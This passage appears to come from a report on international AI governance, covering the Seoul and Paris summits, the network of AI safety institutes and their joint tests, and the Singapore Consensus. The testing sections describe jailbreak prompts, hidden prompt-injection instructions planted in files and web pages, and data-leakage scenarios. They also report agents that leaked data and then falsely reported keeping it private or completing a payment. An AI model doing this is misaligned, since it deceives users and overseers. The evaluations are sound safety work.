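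The critics also objected to how the panel handles disagreement. Its mandate is to document both consensus and dispute, but it presents a "broad consensus" and notes only that members need not endorse every point. Britain had asked in February for published rules on how members would write reports and settle differences. The Safety Report has had such rules since 2024, and it can publish a nominee's dissent. The critics are clearly right here, and the panel could fix the problem quickly.

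The critics' most important objection for research priorities is that the panel did not explain how it chose and ranked its subjects. They thought it gave too much attention to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which are the research interests of some prominent members, and too little to harm from existing systems. The executive summary partly supports this view. But only one of the seven evidence gaps, on biological and chemical weapons, is mainly about catastrophe. The others cover subjects such as jobs, energy and the effect of laws. A funder who worked from the list of gaps would probably spend most of the money on the subjects the critics wanted to promote.

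Tucker and colleagues also found it inconsistent to warn about companies testing their own products and then rely on evidence from companies and people close to them. This is a fair general warning, but one of their examples is weaker. The estimate of how quickly AI agents are progressing to longer tasks comes from METR, a non-profit evaluator that does not develop the models.

The panel does not seem to have replied directly, but its published rules address part of the criticism. Each member has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The panel had full discretion over its text, and the editing staff, though employed by the UN University, answered to panel members on content. These rules reduce the risk of open interference, but readers cannot learn from them whether a member owns shares in an AI company or what happened when two members disagreed about the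 evidence.

### The part played by academies

As far as the published procedures show, national academies did not nominate members to either body. Governments chose the Safety Report's advisory panel, and Bengio chose the writers. The governments' nominees in July 2025 included officials, professors, Canada's chief science adviser and an executive from Sony. Yi Zeng works at an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but the Chinese government nominated him. At the UN, the three reviewing bodies and Guterres selected candidates before the General Assembly voted. An academy could have encouraged a fellow to apply, but no seats were reserved for academies.

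The Royal Society and the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences commented on the 2026 Safety Report as civil society organisations, alongside groups such as Mozilla and RAND. They could point out errors and missing research, but Bengio's team did not have to give their comments more weight than anyone else's.

Academies have had a stronger role with the IPCC. In 2010, after critics found errors in an IPCC report, the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council recommended a rigorous conflict-of-interest policy, and the IPCC adopted one the following year. The UN's AI panel could ask academies for a similar review before its 2027 report, so that it could answer its critics with findings from people who had no part in writing the text.

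## The Seoul summit of 2024 and the network of AI safety institutes

At the Seoul summit, half a year after Bletchley, ten governments and the European Union agreed to connect the AI safety institutes that several of them were setting up. Within six months they had a working body, and its members have since run several joint tests. No earlier AI summit text had led so directly to shared research.

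### The meeting and its texts

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired a leaders' session by video on the first day, and ministers met in Seoul on the second. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union took part, according to the Australian government. The governments did not all endorse the same texts.

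| Text | Endorsed by |
|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 10 countries and the EU |
| Statement of Intent on AI safety science, annexed to the declaration | The same 10 countries and the EU |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU |

The ten were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. India and Kenya endorsed only the ministers' text. China sent a delegation to the ministers' day but endorsed nothing, although it had accepted the Bletchley declaration.

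Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish, before the Paris summit, how they would measure severe risks from their models and what level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each company sets its own threshold, and no outside body can enforce the promise. The companies also promised to prioritise research on AI's risks to society but did not say how much they would spend. The leaders only "note" these commitments in their declaration, published by the Australian government as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

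### The agreement on safety science

The annex, which the UK government published as *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), matters more for research. Its signatories said they intended to coordinate their efforts, "define priorities" and report progress. Possible steps included sharing information about models, monitoring incidents, and creating tests and datasets together. The signatories also declared a "shared ambition" to develop a network among "key partners".

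The Seoul statement is no stronger on paper than the Bletchley resolution to support a network of scientific research. It provides for no budget, secretariat or timetable, and it qualifies several steps with "where appropriate". It probably worked better because fewer governments had to act on it, and most of them had, or were building, an office whose staff could do the work. TIME reported that Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, announced the network at the summit. The American institute was part of her department, so she could give it the task without waiting for Congress.

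Some of the cooperation would have happened without the Seoul summit, since Britain and the United States had agreed seven weeks earlier to carry out at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model. The summit's clearest contribution was to bring in countries such as Singapore and Japan, which later did much of the work.

### San Francisco and the first money

The network's founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya had not signed the Statement of Intent. Germany and Italy had, and were potential members, but the American government confirmed in September 2024 that Kenya would take the final place for now, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

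The members first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the United States as chair. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists the three areas of work they chose: the risks of synthetic content (text, images and sound made by AI), the testing of foundation models (large general models on which developers build other products), and risk assessments for advanced systems. These areas were fairly broad, but they did direct the members' work.

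Before the meeting, the American government announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, according to NIST's fact sheet on the launch. The money was for a joint research agenda, and $3.8 million of it came from USAID, the American foreign aid agency, MeriTalk reported. South Korea, Australia and private foundations supplied the rest, according to the software industry association SIIA.

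The San Francisco meeting therefore combined an agreed subject, a government endorsement and committed money. But the sum was small for research in several countries, and the Trump administration put about a third of it in doubt by dismantling USAID in 2025. The network's best-documented joint research has been on testing, and the institutes seem to have paid for it largely from their ordinary budgets.

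### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's openly available model Llama 3.1 405B. They used three public benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers). Current models already scored close to the maximum on at least two. The institutes accepted this because they wanted to learn how to test together, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

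On one benchmark of school mathematics problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore first recorded 89.9% correct answers, against 94.8% in Britain and 96.4% in the United States. The teams then exchanged code and logs and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's output and extracted its final answers in different ways. After they corrected these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. A ministry comparing the original figures could easily have mistaken a software problem for a real disagreement about the model. The exercise applied the round-robin method of the Versailles materials project to software.

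The institutes deliberately used different methods on a reading test that included unanswerable questions. The model scored 73.3 out of 100 in Britain's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the American institute's. The American institute wrote more detailed instructions and told the model to reason before answering, while the others used basic instructions. Both approaches are valid, since carefully written instructions help show what a skilled attacker could get out of a model and basic ones help show what an ordinary user will see.

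Only the American institute ran the third benchmark, which covered 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests, and made this the subject of their next exercise.

### Safeguards in ten languages

Singapore led the second test. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* gave a first account of it on 10 February 2025, during the Paris summit, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. Nine of the ten members took part, all except the United States.

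The teams tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on violent crime, other crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards). A third model judged whether each response was safe and relevant, and people who knew each language checked its judgements.

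The human evaluators found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, and results in all languages were within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest, with at least one model giving acceptable responses only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

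Automated judging was less reliable than the institutes wanted. The judge model disagreed with people on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Often a response began with a warning and then gave harmful help, and the judge model passed it because of the warning.

Translation also caused problems that better software would not solve. Canada's reviewers, who assessed the Cantonese responses, found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because the poem's copyright in Canada had expired. Vij and colleagues recommend rewriting prompts for each culture instead of translating them literally. They also warn that most results came from a single run and a few reviewers, so the differences between languages are only indicative.

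### Testing agents

In the third exercise, the same nine members tested AI agents. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led tests on cybersecurity (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*).

In Singapore's strand, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious. In others, an innocent request led the agent to a file or web page containing hidden instructions to steal data. Others used requests vague enough to cause an accident. The better agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%, far below the results for ordinary conversation in the second exercise.

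The agents did not necessarily do harm in all the other cases, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not carry it out, and such technical failures were common. Canada's reviewers found that hidden attacks succeeded less often in Farsi than in English because the agents were worse at following the Farsi instructions. A low rate of harm therefore does not prove that an agent has good safeguards, and the reviewers expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

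In the cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two openly available models on 119 hacking puzzles under varied settings. The choice of benchmark affected success far more than any setting. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), added almost no successes. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, hurt one model and barely affected the other, though the report's analysis and summary differ on which.

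The teams also found faults in the tests themselves. In one puzzle, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. An institute working by itself might have counted those failures against the model.

### Singapore and South Korea compare results

The most thorough comparison involved only two institutes, those of Singapore and South Korea. They published a first account in January 2026 as Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). The full report, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), followed in June. It describes 12 office and personal tasks in which an agent might leak data even without an attack.

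The institutes looked for five kinds of failure. An agent might not recognise a password as sensitive, send information to the wrong audience, break a company's rules, collect more data than it needed, or open records outside its task. In one scenario, the agent had to arrange a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes included a reminder, meant only for colleagues, to consider suing the other company.

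The Singaporean and South Korean institutes each designed six scenarios, and both ran all 12, with three unnamed models and ten attempts per model. They used the same scoring criteria and the same judge model but built their software separately. Singapore used imitation tools or tools run locally, while South Korea also connected agents to some live services. They also simulated the human user differently.

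The table gives the share of attempts in which an agent did everything correctly and leaked nothing.

| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's set-up | South Korea's set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore's six | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore's six | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| South Korea's six | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| South Korea's six | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| South Korea's six | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

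Five of the six pairs of results are within five percentage points of each other, although Baek and colleagues emphasise how hard it was to reproduce them. The exception is Model B on Singapore's scenarios, where the gap comes almost entirely from task completion rather than safety. The model leaked nothing in 60 of 60 attempts in Singapore and 59 of 60 in South Korea, but it completed the task correctly 35 times in Singapore and 21 times in South Korea.

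Some individual results differed more than the totals did. On South Korea's scenarios, Model C met 89.7% of the criteria for correctness in Singapore's set-up and 74.2% in South Korea's. Singapore left out eight of the model's 60 attempts because they ran past the limit, which may explain part of the gap.

Both institutes found that agents could complete a task correctly and still leak data. In a scenario where a pushy customer demanded suppliers' names and prices, Models A and C completed every attempt correctly in Singapore's set-up, but leaked data at least once in each attempt. South Korea's results were similar. Because the two institutes built their systems separately, their agreement justifies more confidence in the finding than either result would alone.

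Human reviewers read a tenth of the records and found some odd behaviour, including two failures that the agents' own reports did not show. One agent, handling a refund, reasoned that it must not reveal the company's internal risk flags, then included them in its message to the customer and reported that it had kept them private. Another said it had paid for flights when the browser still showed the payment form, and added the unconfirmed flights to a calendar.

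### The change of American policy

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked the executive order on which much of the American institute's work was based. In June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a narrower task centred on standards, national security and American competitiveness. The United States is not among the published participants in the second and third joint tests, although the cybersecurity strand used the American centre's version of one benchmark.

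In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The trade news service MLex reported in its headline that the network had dropped "safety". Britain had already replaced the word with "security" in its own institute's name that February. Government preferences probably mattered at least as much as the official reasons.

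The new name made it easier for the United States to stay, because measurement is NIST's ordinary work and agreeing on how to run a test does not commit members to a policy. The American government refused to back the 2026 International AI Safety Report and voted against the UN's scientific panel, but it remained in this network. NIST published the members' agreed testing practices in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

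This left the members with a narrower research agenda. Synthetic content, the only subject for which they had announced funding, does not feature in their main statements of 2025 and 2026. In February 2026 they had still not settled whether a test should start from a theory of how a model might cause harm, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Until they settle this, they can improve methods for studying any risk but will find it hard to agree which risk to study first.

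### Why China is outside

Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* pointed out that China's absence was conspicuous from the start because it had attended the Bletchley summit. China had not signed the Statement of Intent, which limits the network to "key partners" without explaining who qualifies. The signatories were the United States and countries with close ties to it, who intended to exchange information about models' capabilities and weaknesses. Washington was restricting China's access to advanced chips at the time, so it was unlikely to include Chinese officials in these exchanges.

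China's membership also faced a practical obstacle. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as safety institutes and "government mandated offices", and China had no single equivalent. In February 2025 a group of Chinese universities, laboratories and state-linked institutes launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart. The lack of a single institute should not by itself prevent membership, since France's member is also a grouping of existing bodies.

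Security is a good reason to keep some work among allies, such as tests of whether a model can help make a weapon, but it doesn't justify excluding China from the joint exercises described here, which relied heavily on public benchmarks and openly available models. The network tested safeguards in Mandarin without an institute from mainland China, where most Mandarin speakers live.

### The network in 2026

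All ten founding members were still listed as members when the network met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine learning conference. They had just completed their first guidance document, for independent organisations that test AI models. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the document's advice on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, getting the best performance out of a model, and keeping logs. Much of this advice deals with problems the institutes had encountered in their own joint tests.

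Members have also divided up some of the open questions. Singapore wrote about testing complete AI systems rather than models alone, and France wrote about what to test first when money and time are limited. Canada argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their tests but withhold sensitive datasets and details of how to get around a model's safeguards. These are short papers rather than experiments, and the network announced no new research fund with them. The members plan further guidance, particularly on agents.

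## The Paris summit of 2025

While the safety institutes were running their second joint test, France was preparing the AI Action Summit, held at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Safety was one of several subjects at the summit, which covered more topics and included more countries than Bletchley had. Its declaration did little for research, and the scientists who met outside Paris a few days before the summit had almost no chance of changing the declaration.

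### A wider agenda

Emmanuel Macron chaired the summit with Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister. Macron put Anne Bouverot, a special envoy who had co-chaired a French government commission on AI, in charge of the preparations. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Summit*, compared with about 150 at Bletchley.

The summit had five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety mostly came under trust. Each theme had a working group, and more than 700 people took part in the groups, according to the French president's office in its *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*.

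Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs, and Abhishek Singh of India's information technology ministry led the group on governance. Its members came from 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations, and met over seven months. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Singh and Verdier, describes the group's task as finding points of consensus and mapping the different fields of AI governance.

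The summit was also meant to promote French business. Bouverot told a parliamentary committee on 5 February that one clear aim was to put France and Europe on the world map of AI, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025). She described about a hundred events around the summit, including science days at Saclay, a cultural programme at the national library and a business day at Station F, a start-up campus.

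In a talk recorded by Appert (2026) in *Game changers stratégiques (IA, géopolitique, innovation)*, Bouverot said she chose to add the environment, which nobody had discussed at Bletchley. She said her American partners opposed this because they did not want to hear about climate, though they admitted that AI was putting pressure on energy supplies. The declaration has a paragraph on "AI and energy" but hardly mentions climate, which may reflect that disagreement.

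### The science days

The Institut Polytechnique de Paris, a group of French engineering schools, organised a conference called "AI, Science, and Society" on 6 and 7 February. One of its members, the École Polytechnique, hosted it. Michael Jordan, a computer scientist and statistician at Berkeley and Inria, was the general chair, and Éric Moulines of the École Polytechnique was the local chair. The conference had 94 speakers and more than 3,800 participants, according to the Institut Polytechnique de Paris' *Science Sheds Light on the Debate at the AI Action Summit* (2025). Three French ministers also attended.

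Several speakers argued for particular research directions. Jordan wanted AI built from many cooperating systems, with ideas borrowed from economics. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought current machine learning was too limited and wanted systems that build a model of the world and use it to plan. Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute wanted AI that reasons about cause and effect. Others presented work on algorithms that use less energy. A funding agency could have supported any of these directions, but the conference did not rank them or combine them into a common list.

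Safety was more prominent at the conference than in the leaders' text. On the morning of 7 February, staff from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the British safety institute joined a two-hour discussion of thresholds, the levels of risk at which a developer or government must act. One panellist came from nuclear safety, where regulators have used such limits for decades. Later that day, Yoshua Bengio presented the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, published nine days earlier, and discussed it with a panel that included Yi Zeng. *Program*, by Jordan and Moulines, also lists a session on the planned UN scientific panel.

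In the Institut Polytechnique de Paris' *About the conference*, the organisers called the conference a "critical prelude" to the summit. Their later account predicts that the conference will influence public policy, but mentions no conclusions sent to the leaders or to the officials drafting the declaration.

The dates make a formal route very unlikely. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, showed drafts to the member states on 14, 21 and 31 January and sent them the final version on 4 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). The member states finished approving it at 7.09 pm on 6 February, according to the Council's *End of written procedure* (2025). Less than an hour earlier, Jordan, LeCun and three colleagues had begun the closing discussion of the conference's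 first day.

The text barely changed after that. In the version of 7 February, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), governments wrote that they had "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance. In the final text they only took note of discussions in other forums, wording that had already appeared in a draft of 30 January. The main late change therefore removed a reference to the mapping that Verdier and Singh's group had worked on for seven months. Scientists who wanted a sentence on research in the statement had to persuade a working group or their own government well before the conference opened.

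### The part played by academies

The Royal Society and the British Academy were official partners at Bletchley. There is no sign that the French Académie des sciences had a similar role in Paris, or any formal channel to the people writing the declaration. The Académie helped write the S7 statements, but those were for the G7, and the 2025 statements went to governments three months after the Paris summit (Académie des sciences, 2025). Its members may well have advised French officials privately.

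France also has a separate Académie des technologies, of which Bouverot is a member. She spoke there about the summit in June 2025, too late for the academy to influence it. There is no known joint statement by other countries' academies for the summit either.

India sent scientific advice through its government's principal scientific adviser, Ajay Sood. He opened an official side event with French diplomats at Sciences Po, a Paris university, on 10 February, according to his office's *India-France AI Policy Roundtable*. The two sides had held a first round table in Bengaluru on 25 January, while governments were still discussing drafts of the declaration, so Indian and French officials could exchange advice in time, though nothing in the final text can be traced to it.

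### What the declaration contains on research

The word "research" appears once in the official English text of the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), in an opening sentence that lists "the academic and research communities" among those who gathered in Paris. The signatories name science as one of three principles behind their actions, but they do not promise to fund any research, and the statement contains nothing like the Bletchley resolution to support a network of scientific research on frontier AI safety.

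Two passages come close to setting research priorities. The signatories recognised "the need to enhance our shared knowledge" of AI's effects on jobs, and wanted a network of observatories to study those effects. They also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use at the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy. Both efforts mainly involve collecting data that governments need but companies have little reason to collect for them.

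The energy observatory was the more promising of the two because an existing agency, with its own analysts, had agreed to run it. The agency's head, Fatih Birol, announced at the summit that the observatory would open on 10 April with data on AI's electricity needs, according to Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations*. Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, said the observatory matched recommendations his organisation had received in a consultation before the summit. The consultation may therefore have influenced the agreed text more than the scientific conference did, although Bouverot wanted the subject on the agenda anyway.

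The signatories also reaffirmed their commitment to the planned UN scientific panel. On safety, they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, without adding new ones.

### How many signed

The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), a French version dated 11 February, lists 60 signatories, comprising 58 states (including the Vatican), the European Union and the African Union Commission. Stanford HAI's figure of sixty countries presumably includes the two organisations. China, which had endorsed none of the Seoul texts, signed this one.

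Other figures circulate for two reasons. The English version from the same day has 73 lines because it includes Estonia twice and adds bodies such as UNESCO, Inria and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Other governments also seem to have signed late, which the Élysée had said was possible. Two days after the summit, Climate Action counted 61 countries and the same two organisations. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives a figure of 64.

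### The money and Current AI

Governments and companies announced very large sums in Paris, but almost all of the money was for investment in industry.

| Announcement | Sum | Who was to provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI | $400 million | France, other governments, foundations and companies |
| AI investment in France | €109 billion | Private companies |
| European "AI Champions" plan | €150 billion | About 20 companies |
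| InvestAI | €200 billion | Investors, through a European Commission initiative |

The two European totals probably overlap. The announcements were partly a response to Stargate, a $500 billion American plan for data centres. Bouverot also doubted that plan and thought its backers probably had a tenth of the money. The same caution should apply to the European figures.

Current AI is a foundation for public-interest AI, meaning data, software and other resources that anyone can use. The French government and the AI Collaborative, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy, led the initial funding. Google, Salesforce, the MacArthur Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation also contributed, according to Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025). Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*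 (2025) reported that the founders hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. That would be $500 million a year, about a fifth of the US federal budget line for AI research in 2025.

The foundation planned to pay for open-source tools and better access to datasets in fields such as health, education and the media, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI*. This could greatly help a researcher who works on medical AI in a language with little digital text. But the founders did not name scientific questions that the money should help answer.

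The declaration refers to a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator" with nine founding members: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. This platform seems to have become Current AI. Italy approved the declaration but reserved its decision on joining the platform, because "there are not enough details about it available to date". That was a reasonable position for a finance ministry, since governments were approving the platform before its organisers had explained it properly.

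It is not clear how much of the $400 million Current AI has since paid out, or on what. The announcements are good evidence that money was pledged, but only weakly suggest that any laboratory received a grant. Until the foundation's spending is known, the Paris summit can be credited with securing pledges for public-interest AI, but not with completing the third stage of coordination.

A separate Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI began with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and ten countries, according to the French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). France leads it with two UN agencies. Its partners agreed to hold discussions and start joint projects, which might lead to research on AI that uses less power.

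### Why the United States and Britain refused

The United States did not immediately give a reason for refusing to sign, according to Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill of Reuters. Its vice-president, J. D. Vance, had warned against "excessive regulation" in his Paris speech. South Asia Times' *58 countries except US,UK sign Paris Summit statement for inclusive AI* (2025) also uses that phrase to describe the American view. Bouverot remembered the speech as very aggressive, and as a declaration that the United States led the world in AI and intended to keep its lead.

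The declaration's vocabulary was probably a bigger reason for the refusal than fear of regulation, because the declaration regulates nothing. A week earlier, the newsletter Transformer published the 30 January draft in *Leaked* and predicted that its emphasis on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability would put off the Trump administration. The American objections to discussing climate also suggest that the vocabulary mattered.

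Britain's refusal was more surprising, since Britain had started the summit series. According to Pineau and colleagues, a spokesperson for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that Britain would only ever join initiatives "in the UK's national interest". The government later said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Some people suspected that Britain was simply following Washington. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the British safety institute, had argued in Transformer that Britain should strongly consider refusing if the Americans did.

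Going by their stated reasons, the American government was worried about too much regulation, while the British government wanted more substance on security. A draft with stronger language on dangerous models might have satisfied the British, but it would not have helped much with the Americans.

### Whether Paris dropped safety

Critics thought the summit had abandoned the purpose of the series. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, called the draft "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Bradley complained that it contained nothing concrete on technical research or government testing. Transformer also reported that Bouverot had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes the change more neutrally, as a move from safety to AI adoption.

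The best evidence for the critics is that the Paris declaration does not mention risk thresholds. In Seoul, ministers had agreed to identify levels of risk that would be severe without proper safeguards, and hoped to develop proposals before the Paris summit. Specialists had also spent a morning on these thresholds at the science days.

Supporters of the French approach could point to the countries Bletchley had left out. Seven African states signed in Paris, whereas three African governments had been invited to Bletchley. Four Latin American states also signed, and Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco and Chile were founding members of the public-interest platform. António Guterres told the summit that the power of AI "sits in the hands of a few" and warned against a world of AI haves and have-nots, according to the United Nations.

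The unions had also wanted Bletchley to discuss how employers use software to manage workers. In Paris the OECD presented a survey on this subject covering more than 6,000 firms in six countries, and the speakers included a representative of the International Trade Union Confederation. The survey provided useful evidence on a harm that was already happening, and a summit devoted to frontier AI would probably not have included it.

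Both readings are largely right. France brought in neglected countries and subjects, but left the governments' earlier work on severe risks out of the declaration. It could have included both by keeping one paragraph on safety research alongside those on energy and work, with questions taken from the Safety Report published in January. Scientists who wanted such an agenda met in Singapore that April to write their own.

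## The Singapore meetings of 2025 and 2026 and their list of research priorities

On 26 April 2025, ten weeks after the Paris summit, more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials met in Singapore to agree on which technical questions in AI safety most needed study, a task the summits had mostly left to others. They published the result on 8 May as the Singapore Consensus, and a second meeting revised it in 2026.

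### Why Singapore convened the meeting

The government of Singapore ran the conference through the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), its agency for digital industry and media. The journalist Pascale Davies wrote in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* that Singapore chose not to wait for the next summit, in India. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, told her that the Paris summit had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". He also said the mood in Singapore was the exact opposite of the mood in Paris, according to The Star's *Researchers reboot push for AI safety after Paris summit bust* (2025).

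Tegmark helped organise the conference, so he had a reason to praise it. A meeting of this size, held alongside Singapore's first AI Research Week, probably took longer than ten weeks to plan. Disappointment with Paris is therefore more likely to explain why the researchers were enthusiastic than why Singapore first decided to invite them.

Singapore had its own reasons for holding the meetings. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Josephine Teo (2026), the minister for digital development, said that the country could not outspend the largest investors in AI and wanted to attract companies and researchers by being a trusted place to work. She also worried about depending on foreign systems that Singapore could not fully inspect. A shared research agenda gives such a country some influence over research it could not pay for alone.

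### How the contributors wrote the text

The first edition began as a draft by a planning committee of eight scientists, three working in the United States, two in China, two in Canada and one in Singapore. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes the draft as a synthesis of proposals from the International AI Safety Report and more than a dozen other research agendas. Three of these agendas came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and two more came from British and American government institutes.

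The committee sent the draft to everyone attending, received comments in writing and in person, and revised it several times. The final version came out 12 days after the meeting. This process was an efficient way to get a readable text from 100 people, but it gave the eight scientists a large influence, because a participant who wanted a different structure had to argue against a complete draft.

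In January 2026, Singapore's government was still assessing whether a second edition was needed, according to *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week*. There was also a workshop on what was working in the first edition and what was missing, announced in *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities* by Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub. The contributors then updated the text by much the same process, with a larger steering committee.

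| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 26 April | 17–19 May |
| Participants | More than 100, from 11 countries | More than 100, from 13 countries |
| Committee | 8 members | 14 members |
| Members' places of work | US 3, China 2, Canada 2, Singapore 1 | China 5, US 4, Singapore 3, Canada 2 |
| Main areas | Risk assessment, development, control | The same three and societal resilience |
| Published | 8 May | July |
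| Additional report | None | Risk management for AI agents |

The dates of the second meeting come from IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026*; the published text gives only 18 and 19 May, the days of the main conference. The 2025 committee consisted entirely of academics, while the 2026 committee also included an IMDA official and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading American developers founded.

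Two non-profits, the Future of Life Institute and Concordia AI, helped IMDA run the second exchange. The Future of Life Institute, an American group led by Tegmark, is best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Concordia AI is based in Beijing and promotes cooperation on AI safety between China and other countries. Each had a member on the steering committee and supplied staff to the secretariat and the writing team. The three lead writers were Oskar Galeev of Concordia, Stephen Casper of Harvard and Sören Mindermann of Cambridge.

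This arrangement probably made it easier to bring Chinese and Western scientists together, since Concordia has contacts that a Western organiser would take years to develop. But the Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI policy, and some of its views appear in the text. The chapter on development includes a diagram from *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the institute's executive director, that defines artificial general intelligence as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. The conclusion also warns against treating AI as a race between global powers, which is a political judgement rather than a research priority, though many scientists would agree with it.

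### Who contributed in 2026

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list 115 people as committee members, writers or contributors, not counting five who worked only in the secretariat. The table sorts them by main employer. Some cases are debatable, so the numbers are approximate.

| Kind of employer | People | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profit organisations and think tanks | 36 | Future of Life Institute, Concordia AI, Partnership on AI |
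| Universities and research institutes | 34 | National University of Singapore, Tsinghua, Oxford, Shanghai AI Lab |
| Companies and industry bodies | 20 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei |
| Governments and their agencies | 16 | IMDA, Japan's AI Safety Institute, EU AI Office |
| Other or unclear | 9 | UN Development Programme |

About 27 of the 115 contributors worked for organisations based in Singapore, about 27 for American ones and 21 for Chinese ones. Britain came next with seven, followed by Canada, France and Switzerland with about three each, and India and South Korea with two each. These figures are based on employers' home countries, not contributors' nationalities. Organisations from three countries therefore employed about two-thirds of the contributors, which is reasonable for a text on frontier AI but rather narrow for one with "global" in its title. The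 contributors acknowledge that they wrote in English and represented only some parts of the world.

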